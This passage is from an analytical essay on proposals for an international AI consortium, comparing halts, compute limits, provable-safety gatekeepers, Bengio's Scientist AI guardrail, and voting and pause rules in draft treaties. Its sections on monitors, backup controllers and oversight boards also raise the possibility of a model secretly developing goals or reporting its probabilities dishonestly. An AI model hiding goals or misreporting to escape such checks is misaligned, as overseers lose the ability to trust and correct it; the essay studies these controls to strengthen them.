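The agreement has no end date. The MIRI draft suggests that states might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". The plan therefore leaves the joint project until the end. Hausenloy and colleagues would open a laboratory to find out how to build powerful AI safely, whereas the MIRI drafters want good evidence on that question before a joint project begins.

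They also reject the popular shortcut of having AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems might not be good enough and more capable ones might already be dangerous. The halt could therefore last decades.

MAGIC gives its members a reason to stay, whereas the MIRI draft relies mostly on penalties for leaving. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. These measures are meant to make *L* in the earlier inequality very large.

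The drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. Both the United States and China would have to agree to relax the halt, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. The plan leaves existing models running, partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models now do far more of that research, so inspectors would have to watch what they are doing as well as what developers are training.

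### The objection to exempting a laboratory

If nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely, an international laboratory doesn't know either. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes this objection in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. It compares the laboratory to a group of alchemists, who are no better at turning lead into gold together than alone.

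The choice of limit makes the problem worse. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want exemptions for their own important projects. If exceeding it might be disastrous, the joint laboratory shouldn't exceed it either. A ban with no exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts the people in charge of it.

The usual reply is that the laboratory may stop, as MAGIC would have to if it could not prove a model safe. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that the laboratory's leaders would stop, because they would have to turn down thousands of proposals over decades while capable scientists promised them a cure for cancer. The supplement cites the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with their test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, and NASA, which launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays in quick succession. It concludes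 that people seem unable to tolerate more than three delays.

Two disasters are too few to establish a rule like that, and NASA has postponed many launches more than three times. The worry about incentives is still a good one. People who run a laboratory usually think their job is to produce something, and they would find it hard to report every year for thirty years that they had decided not to.

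One remedy is to cap the laboratory's work too, so that a bad decision by its director could not take development past a limit governments had set beforehand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve development above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban it for everyone, including the laboratory, above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues also has two limits, but defines them by risk instead of compute and keeps the upper ban until adequate safety and control methods exist.

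The alchemists' objection is strongest against a laboratory that would only train larger versions of existing models, but MAGIC is supposed to look for different designs. An amount of compute that would be too dangerous for an ordinary model might be acceptable for one whose behaviour has known bounds. Finding such designs would answer the objection, but if none can be found, the laboratory will have nothing safe to build.

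### An inspectorate and a laboratory together

Belfield has the most developed plan for running an inspectorate and a laboratory side by side. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant for Belfield to work on the idea, and the scheme on its website was an early version of the plan. The two texts therefore shouldn't count as independent support for pairing the bodies.

The inspectorate would check each country's own rules for frontier AI against common standards, and only countries that passed could buy advanced chips in large quantities. That would give countries a reason to accept inspection, and access to the laboratory's models would give them less reason to train their own.

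Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date quickly, so a country that stockpiled them before breaking the rules would soon fall behind. A basic register of chip owners could start with reports from only six companies. Belfield concedes that the controls would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and algorithms that need less compute. Countries shut out of the market might also resent the arrangement for dividing countries into haves and have-nots, a complaint critics have made about the NPT for decades.

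Under Belfield's plan, the partners would first run a pilot project to train one frontier model, and scale the project up if it went well. They would bring in the remaining private and national projects only after that, by selling the best chips preferentially, and perhaps eventually exclusively, to the joint project for a set period. Hausenloy and colleagues would impose the ban first and build the laboratory afterwards. Belfield's order is easier on governments, because they could see the laboratory working before they gave anything up, but the race would continue in the meantime.

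The membership changed as the plan developed. The grant summary describes an international scientific cooperative. The full paper proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies, because Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Belfield expects the inspectorate to leave China out as well. Chinese developers would then face export controls but would not be part of any agreement to restrain development.

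## What AI would the consortium build, and could it show that the AI is safe?

A joint laboratory is worth exempting from a ban only if it can build safer AI than companies were building. The software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple would release an AI system only with a mathematical proof about its effects. Yoshua Bengio would build an AI that makes predictions but pursues no goals. The philosopher William MacAskill would reserve only the most dangerous kinds of AI for the international project and leave the rest to companies.

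All three carry a safety tax, meaning the capability, time or money that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design.

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple published the first version of the plan in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Dalrymple would separate learning about the world, planning, and acting, whereas companies usually train one large network to do everything. People could then examine the AI's picture of the world before relying on its plans. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie wrote in April 2023 after discussions with Dalrymple, gives the fullest explanation.

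The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the world. Language models close to AGI would draft it from some two million scientific papers, and human experts would check it line by line. Software similar to what programmers use to track changes would record who approved each part and where the experts disagreed. The model would cover different sciences at different scales, since a robot needs the laws of chemistry to do a chemistry experiment but mostly doesn't need them to cross an empty room.

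The participants would then write their requirements in the language of the world model. AI systems would help them, and would also search for situations that meet the requirements but would still leave people unhappy. Most requirements would be prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's risk of death. Dalrymple's analogy is that you can protect your hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

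Prohibitions are easier to write than a full account of human values, but they limit what the AI can do. Dalrymple would forbid the AI to cross certain boundaries, including the boundary of a person's body. It could then protect people from violence or pandemics but probably couldn't stop them dying of cancer. This would disappoint governments that had joined partly for medical benefits.

The participants' requirements would conflict, so a program would choose among possible policies, the rules by which an AI picks its actions. Turan, Collins and colleagues, who planned a small prototype with Dalrymple in 2023, favoured Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose country A gains 10 and country B gains 1 under one policy, while each gains 5 under another. Nash bargaining picks the second policy because its product is larger (25 against 10),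 even though its total is smaller (10 against 11). Gains are measured from what each party would get without a deal, so a country with a strong AI industry could hold out for more.

Developers would train the policies inside the world model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A simulator would look for ways the current policy could go wrong and add them to the training. Another AI would then search for a proof that the policy meets the requirements, and a much simpler program would check the proof. Users would have to trust the checker but not the AI that found the proof.

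In use, the approved policy would assign small tasks to narrow AI systems and monitor them. Each system's reward would turn negative after a deadline, so it would score best by finishing and stopping before then. Kolly and Segerie suggest a deadline of one minute for a narrow system and one week for the policy in charge. This mechanism would not let operators shut a system down on demand.

### What a safety proof covers

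Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contrasts proofs with the way companies test models. Testers try a finite set of prompts, and a clean result tells them little about the prompts they left out. Skilled attackers are more inventive, but they can't try everything either. A proof can cover infinitely many situations:

For every C in I, P(unsafe | C) ≤ p

Here C is a starting condition, I is the set of conditions that the modellers have described, and p is the risk they accept. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) bases such a guarantee on three components: the world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit.

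For example, an AI might control the gate of a water tank with walls 9 metres high. In the world model, rain raises the level by at most half a metre an hour, and an open gate lowers it by one metre an hour. The requirement is that the tank never overflows. The AI checks the level every hour and opens the gate for the next hour if the water is above 8 metres.

If the water starts at 8 metres or below, an hour of rain with the gate closed can raise it to 8.5 metres at most. If it is above 8 metres at the next check, the gate opens and the level falls by at least half a metre, back to 8 or below. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, so the water never passes 8.5 metres. This reasoning covers every starting level up to 8 metres and every pattern of rain within the limit, which no amount of testing could do.

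Now suppose the gate has at most a one-in-a-million chance of jamming in any hour. Over 100 hours, the risk of a jam is at most 1 in 10,000, the limit Dalrymple uses as an illustration. Dalrymple's limit, however, counts only harm that wouldn't have happened if the AI had done nothing.

If a storm brings 1.5 metres of rain an hour, the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also doesn't cover anything missing from the requirement. If nobody wrote down that the released water mustn't flood the road below, the AI can flood the road and still be certified.

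The real risk is therefore at most p + q, where q is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If p is 0.01% and q is 1%, the bound is 1.01%, and proving a smaller p would hardly lower it.

Dalrymple's remedy is to prove the result for a family of world models and accept only policies that pass in the worst of them. The tank example does this on a small scale, since it covers all rainfall up to the limit rather than a single forecast. But a cautious enough world model rules out every useful action. If the modellers allow for more rain than the gate can drain, for example, no policy passes.

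For a general AI agent, q would be very hard to reduce. To prove that the agent won't break into a computer, the modellers would need to describe security flaws that nobody has found, or else forbid any action that might exploit one. Physics also takes a lot of computation to model, since simulating the quantum behaviour of a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. The modellers could leave out much of that physics and have the AI avoid risky experiments, but they would still have to model people, and nobody has a scientific model of how an AI's advice changes what millions of people believe.

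### Why the plan involves several governments

Kolly and Segerie list the safety tax among their main criticisms. They expect the plan to be slow and expensive, and think the major companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Turan and colleagues say this slowdown is probably good if every company commits to it. Otherwise, some companies will find the tax too high and take a riskier path.

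Dalrymple models the choice between safe and mainstream AI as a game between two players. The safe path takes ten years, during which it yields about 17% of what mainstream AI would earn. With later income discounted at 5.33% a year, a player on the safe path keeps about 66% of the total value, so the safety tax is about a third. In the game, mainstream AI has a 50% chance of a disastrous accident, compared with 0.6% for the safe design. A player who chooses safe AI against a mainstream rival has a 5% chance of winning the race.

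The table gives one player's expected payoff. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and 0 means an accident.

| | Rival chooses safe AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. Both prefer joint safety to a race, but neither wants to be the only one bearing the burden of safety. A credible agreement could move them from a race to joint safety without any punishment.

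That result depends heavily on the assumed 50% risk of an accident. With the other numbers unchanged, a player who puts the risk below about 34% does better by racing, even against a rival who has committed to safety. A government that believes the risk is 10% would need penalties, or a share in something valuable, to stay in the agreement. Safety is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if the risk is above roughly 93%.

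Dalrymple has other reasons for wanting an international coalition. Different companies are good at different parts of the work, so the work suits a programme with many participants, like the International Space Station. Leaders may also be more willing to join if they can see how the participants would decide what the finished AI is for.

These are good reasons to cooperate, but weaker reasons to set up a single laboratory. The game requires both sides to commit, and restrictions checked by inspectors could provide that commitment. Dalrymple also suggests that parties who distrust each other might check each other's systems with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. If that worked, rival states could build verified AI separately.

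The world model is the part that would benefit most from being shared, but sharing it might also help outsiders train their own AI. Gabin Kolly told a reader that the models probably shouldn't be public, and conceded that keeping them private would make it harder to invite researchers from around the world.

### The roadmap and the missing prototypes

Dalrymple's roadmap puts the consortium at the end, as its fourth stage.

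| Stage | Planned date | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic research and proofs of concept |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Companies formally agree to invest more in the plan |
| 4 | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | An international consortium builds the system |

This nearly reverses MAGIC's order, because researchers would have evidence for a design before governments set up a body to build it. That is a more sensible use of a consortium, though it leaves the companies free to race in the meantime.

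Dalrymple argues that if any of the plan's technical assumptions is false, the researchers will find out before they deploy anything, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is true of the project itself, but if everyone else is still racing when it fails in 2029, the world will still face the risks of whatever AI the others have built.

According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected the world model to be one of humanity's most significant science projects and still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion dollars. They give no breakdown of the cost. In a review posted below their article, one reader found the comparison very implausible and doubted that anybody could use the method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed to the reader about the minimum that useful AI should manage. AI has since become much better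 at drafting models and proofs, which may have made drafting less expensive, but the cost of having experts check the drafts has not fallen in the same way.

About two years after the article appeared, one of its two authors reviewed the plan's progress. Dalrymple had done much better than expected at raising money and building coalitions, but the technical work was behind schedule. The roadmap had included a toy version set in the video game *Super Mario*, followed by a trial on electricity grids, but the reviewer knew of no public prototype. This was the reviewer's main reason for not recommending such research programmes to policymakers. It's a fair reason, because governments shouldn't build a consortium around a method that researchers can't make work in a simple game, even though success in a game wouldn't show that the method scales to the whole world.

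### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The plan's main funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Under the original thesis, Dalrymple would use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within limits it has proved safe. The programme would demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Success was supposed to persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only with gatekeepers.

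ARIA has changed most of that. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why ARIA had cancelled the main machine-learning project. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, because ordinary frontier models were about to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It later cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster than it expected and companies were making high-risk models openly available.

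Nora Ammann now runs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027, before the date set for the consortium. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both active and closed theory projects, and open funding for cybersecurity. The best-funded attempt at the plan has therefore given up the political route to a joint laboratory but kept much of the mathematics.

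The new direction is more achievable. AI agents would write software and proofs that it is correct, and people would check the proofs' assumptions. This method suits software because the proofs mostly need to model a programming language and a processor, which engineers can describe exactly. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter.

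Physical systems are harder. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Researchers hope instead to train a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Since verifying one network that runs one grid is still a research problem, present methods can't certify a general AI agent that writes emails, spends money and persuades people.

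A consortium that accepted this could still do useful work by keeping its general models inside the laboratory, using them to write software and control systems, and releasing only the products that pass the proof checker. For physical tasks, Dalrymple describes combining an unproven main controller with a monitor and a simple backup. Before each action, the monitor checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. For the tank, the backup could be a device that opens the gate.

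None of this obviously requires the consortium to train models above the limit for everyone else. ARIA dropped its machine-learning project because companies' models could already supply much of what the plan needed, and that reasoning also applies to a joint laboratory. The consortium could justify an exemption only if it needed proofs that existing models can't find, or needed to build a different kind of AI.

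### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes a different kind. Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and that June Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop it. Companies train their models to imitate people and to please them, and Bengio thinks both can give a model goals of its own. Scientist AI would only explain what it observes. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories:

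P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. The system should express doubt when good theories disagree, whereas a chatbot may give one confident answer.

Scientists could use such a system to interpret data and choose experiments. It could also work as a guardrail, estimating the chance that each action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 30% under another with the remaining 10%. The weighted average is about 3%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average, but would block it if it used the highest estimate from any plausible theory.

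In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and others derived mathematical bounds for the cautious version. The bounds assume that the true theory is among those the system considers, much like Dalrymple's assumption about the world model. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, because nobody can list every theory about the world.

The 2025 paper lays out a research plan, not a finished system. Even if the system were built, current methods couldn't prove that a large network reports its probabilities honestly or that it hasn't developed goals during training. Engineers can check its forecasts against outcomes, but accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare, dangerous ones.

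People could also turn the predictor into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop. The predictor would have no goals of its own, but the combined system would pursue whatever goal the user chose. A predictor accurate enough about biology to help with vaccines might also help someone make a pathogen.

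If the consortium couldn't certify its predictor, it should offer the system as a supervised adviser, not as verified AI. The laboratory could keep the weights, limit what outsiders can ask, and have people decide on every consequential action. The predictor would still be worth using as a guardrail on agents, alongside other checks, even without guarantees on its estimates. In exchange for safety, members would mainly give up AI autonomy, which is a lot of what companies now sell.

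### Reserving only the most dangerous AI

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026), MacAskill proposes differential development, which means speeding up the AI abilities that reduce risk while holding back those that create it. MacAskill argues that most plans for an international project, including his own earlier ones, are too blunt because they reserve all development above a compute threshold for the project. This would stop companies from building the most helpful AI as well as the most dangerous.

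Under the alternative, the international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a high compute threshold and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. MacAskill worries most about automated AI research, because it could make progress too fast for people to respond. It could also let a country or company turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

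The law could require companies to get permission for every training run above the threshold, which they would receive if they were trusted and accepted oversight. Alternatively, it could let companies train freely but make it a crime to produce a model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. MacAskill considers the first option more restrictive and the second riskier. Either way, the rules would affect only a handful of companies, so the project could audit models during training or place supervisors among a company's staff.

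Governments would meanwhile promote AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, education and negotiation. They could fund it with grants and prizes, commit in advance to buying systems that meet a certain standard, or have the international project build them. Some of these tools would be useful to a country even if its rivals used them. For example, an AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties works better if both sides have one.

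The safety tax on companies would be much lower than under MAGIC, since they could keep selling advanced AI. Countries outside the project would get more of the benefits, and so have less reason to start their own programmes. But MacAskill names two difficulties that might make the proposal unworkable. The rules have to cover every sufficiently dangerous ability, and it must be hard for third parties to add forbidden abilities to a permitted model.

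The overlap between coding tools and AI research is already a serious problem. Machine-learning research consists largely of writing and testing software, and Ammann notes that AI agents now write more code in an hour than teams of programmers once wrote in months. A company could train a coding model for banks and find that it is also good at AI research. Useful forecasting tools also overlap with research, because they have to read papers, propose explanations and test them.

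One reader asked how anyone would decide what to forbid. MacAskill addresses this in the article by comparing the problem to financial fraud, which the law forbids without being able to specify every case. The comparison works reasonably well for a company that deliberately trains an AI researcher, but less well for accidents. A court can punish fraud years later and return some of the money, whereas nobody can recall model weights after thousands of people have copied them.

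The second difficulty is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. It usually needs far less compute than the original run, so a third party could add a forbidden ability without coming near the threshold. The MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models would cover only large efforts.

MacAskill's scheme requires showing that a model lacks certain abilities, though it doesn't require a mathematical proof that the model is safe. A test can show that a model is able to design better chips. But if the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompt, software tools or extra training that would bring it out. Present methods can therefore catch obvious violations, but they can't certify that a permitted general model lacks these abilities.

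The consortium should then put the burden of proof on the developer. A large general model that regulators couldn't clear would count as reserved. A permitted model with powerful general abilities would stay on its developer's servers, where staff could watch for misuse, refuse fine-tuning requests and withdraw the model. Narrow forecasting or negotiation tools could be released more freely if testers tried to extend them and failed. MacAskill would accept slightly more danger from the forbidden abilities in return for the helpful ones, but concedes that the difficulties may be too great. In that case, the fallback would be a compute limit on all large training runs, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

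## Who would control the consortium?

In a joint laboratory, several governments would share the decision about whether the evidence that a model is safe is good enough. MacAskill's plan "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026 with a draft treaty in plain English, contains the most detailed rules for how they might do so. It is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

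MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, and he doesn't want any single country to end up controlling superintelligence. But he also assumes that the United States won't join a project it doesn't largely run. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a compromise in which other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run everything else day to day.

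Forethought presents the plan as unfinished work that it doesn't expect to continue, and MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong. Still, negotiators would have to settle the same details, and a few of them determine who would control the consortium.

### Founders, contractors and an expiry date

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because they are essential to the chip industry, which gives them some hard power over AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out makes China more likely to join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei".

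Fewer than a tenth of the world's people live in the nine founding countries. MacAskill concedes that this arrangement is unjust to everyone else, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

Other countries (including China), the EU and the largest companies could become ordinary members by buying equity and accepting the rules. Members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. They would also have to accept oversight to check that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate AI research.

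The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Hiring a company gets an experienced team working quickly, but it leaves governments supervising a contractor that knows far more about the models than they do.

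The treaty would be provisional. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could rule on when AGI had arrived. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions early, which is sensible, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if the members can't agree on a replacement. If the interim rules continued, the United States would have little reason to negotiate away its majority, and five years after AGI it might be in a stronger position than ever.

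### Counting the votes

Votes follow equity, which the plan divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, mainly those that accept the limit on training | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States has 52% of the votes, so it can make ordinary decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, so the United States needs support from other members, and they can't pass a major decision without the United States.

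If all the equity is voted, the nine founders hold 67%, barely more than the 66.7% they need, so they would have to stay almost unanimous to pass a proposal without outside support. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, and losing any one of them would defeat the proposal. All other countries and companies together would hold 33%, too little to block anything the founders agreed on.

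In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could then block a decision the United States wanted, however little equity they had. This is the plan's best check on American power, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

That omission matters because the treaty also doesn't explain how to count equity that carries no votes. Companies may own shares but may not vote. Suppose they own N% of the equity and the project ignores those shares when it counts votes. The American share of the vote is then

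52 / (100 − N)

The United States would hold two thirds of the votes if companies bought 22% of the shares, and they could buy up to 23%. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The same problem would arise on the first day, before any of that 23% had been sold, if unsold shares didn't count toward the total.

The project could instead set the threshold at two thirds of all equity, including equity whose holders don't vote. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points from other voters. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote. The plan gives them equity, but the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member.

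| Who votes | American share if only voting equity counts | Where the United States finds 14.7 points if all equity counts |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder of equity | 52% | Among the other 48 |
| Everyone except companies, which hold 23% | 67.5% | Among the other 25 |
| Founders only | 77.6% | Among the other 15 |

In the bottom row, the counting method determines whether the United States controls the consortium or almost every founder has a veto. Adding the six-of-nine rule to the treaty would remove most of the danger, because the United States would need five partners however the shares were counted.

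One reader objected that this scheme would let the Five Eyes run the world. They are five of the nine founders, and with an equal split they would have about 60% of the votes, which is too few to make major decisions by themselves. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so for those the objection is too mild.

The smallest founders might not get a seat on the board of governors, which would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2%.

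### Ordinary and major decisions

The treaty's list of major decisions includes:

- which company to hire
- constraints on the model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to a private company
- whether to turn away a would-be member, or rule that a country is no longer in good standing
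- amending the treaty and enforcing its rules

The model spec is a strong candidate for this list because a government that secretly controlled the AI's loyalties wouldn't need to win votes. MacAskill's example of a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

Requiring two thirds of the votes for enforcement is a stranger choice, because it would let the United States block any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself.

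The list doesn't include starting or stopping a training run. It also leaves out the project's powers to change the 10²⁷ FLOP limit as algorithms improve and to license members to exceed it. The United States, the largest partner, could therefore apparently raise the limit the other founders had accepted, or license an American company to exceed it, without their consent.

The word "deploy" leaves another gap, because the contractor could use a new model internally for the automated AI research that worries MacAskill most and argue that this isn't deployment.

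A responsible scaling policy, which commits a developer to stronger safeguards or a halt as its models become more capable, might close these gaps. Members would have to approve the policy by a two-thirds vote, and the other founders could insist that it include rules for training runs and internal use. But the United States could block a policy it found too strict, and the draft doesn't require members to agree on one before work begins.

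### The European blueprint

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) gives no single country a majority. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area states plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The plan does not ban AI development outside the consortium, so its rules would need additions before they could govern a monopoly.

A board of national political representatives would control the institute. CFG prefers politicians to scientists or industry leaders because it argues that AI is already political and that a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. Each country's votes would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic decisions, such as admitting new members, could require a supermajority of the full members and another of the founders. MacAskill's treaty lacks a similar double requirement. CFG leaves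 the exact thresholds for the founders to negotiate.

The board would appoint the executive director, receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily work. The director would choose the other senior managers and could overrule them. CFG takes this division of authority from the European Space Agency, and worries that governments with more control would steer money to their own industries. It also argues that public bodies tend to audit small matters closely while nobody examines the large strategic decisions.

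Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would work only on less sensitive projects. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access, or expel it for misconduct such as sharing technology without permission. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no comparable procedure.

CFG commissioned a comparison of six existing institutions to choose the consortium's legal form. It settled on a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a new treaty organisation would normally take years.

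Setting up the consortium as an EU Joint Undertaking would be quick but has drawbacks. EU institutions would write and amend the founding regulation, so Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom would have no vote on it despite being founders. EuroHPC, an existing Joint Undertaking, was slow to hire and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. CFG blames unclear lines of responsibility for its administrative troubles. A Joint Undertaking also can't forbid anyone to train models outside its own laboratory, so governments that wanted such restrictions would still need a treaty and national laws.

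### What would stop the host from taking over?

Voting rules don't protect a laboratory from a government that decides to ignore them. Under Intelsat for AGI, half the computing power would be in the United States and the contractor would probably be American. The treaty text puts the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so a literal reading would allow all the computing power to be located there.

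MacAskill anticipates a seizure. The summary of the plan gives every founder access to kill switches in the data centres and splits the encrypted model weights among the founders. The draft treaty mentions neither safeguard. This legal problem is simpler than the security problem of whether engineers could make the safeguards work.

The host would also have lawful ways to take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct charge of AGI development. The Defense Production Act already lets the executive control the supply of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute how far a president could go in practice without Congress or the courts. The Act would presumably apply to an American company working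 for the consortium, so the other members should want Congress to exempt the project before they contribute any money. A later Congress could repeal the exemption, but it would have to do so publicly.

The other founders' main leverage is the chip supply chain. MacAskill lists threats that might persuade the United States to join, such as withholding chips or the machines that make them, and the same threats might persuade it to keep its word. Cutting off supply would take effect slowly, though, because the seized data centres would already be full of chips. If the project had just built AGI, a shortage two years later might come too late to matter.

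This is a good argument for MacAskill's suggestion that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. Their bargaining power will be greatest before the project starts, and they could use it to get the safeguards written into the treaty and more of the computers located outside the United States.

### Who could halt a training run?

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be able to abort a training run, but someone must have the authority to do so. Under MacAskill's treaty, aborting a run would be an ordinary decision, so the United States would make it, and eight worried founders could not outvote the United States.

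Hastings-Woodhouse's design is for a purely American project, but it deals with this problem much more thoroughly. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of an AI system's permissions. At set checkpoints, work would stop until the developers presented a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to continue. Between checkpoints, either technical staff or leaders could order an emergency pause.

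The board would need to hear about problems early. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list or effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute accounts for both the number of operations and improvements in algorithms. In their safety frameworks, OpenAI tested models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think.

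Emergency alerts would be modeled on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. An international version would have to alert every founder at the same time, or the host would have a head start in deciding how to respond.

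An international board could make it easier to pause a training run than to continue one. For example, any founder might be able to pause a run for 30 days, while resuming it or starting a larger one would take two thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. An unnecessary month's delay would cost money, but members could recover from it. A government could use pauses to stall the project or extract concessions, so the treaty would have to limit how often each founder could call one.

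MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives each member of the governing council a veto over the technical body. A member could use it to prolong the halt on development, or to keep open a loophole that the technical body wants to close. A consortium's laboratory should let any member veto a decision to go ahead, but not a decision to stop.

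### Who would judge the laboratory's safety?

Intelsat for AGI doesn't propose an independent safety assessor. Its treaty defines a safe model as one that has been extensively tested and can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, but doesn't name anyone to run the tests. The contractor would know the model best but would also want to keep the contract. The governments voting on deployment would receive profits in proportion to their equity, so the countries with the most votes would earn the most if deployment were approved.

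CFG's proposal adds two expert boards. One of them, the Mission Alignment Board, would audit important decisions and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the political board's approval. That would make it hard for a new government to pack the board, but it might also make the board insular.

The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of outside experts, would advise on whether to scale up or release a model. It would also help write the institute's safety framework, help make sure that staff follow it, and audit how well they do. Nobody should audit compliance with rules they helped write and enforce, even if they don't work for the director. The political board above it would have no formal external oversight, so there would be nowhere else to appeal.

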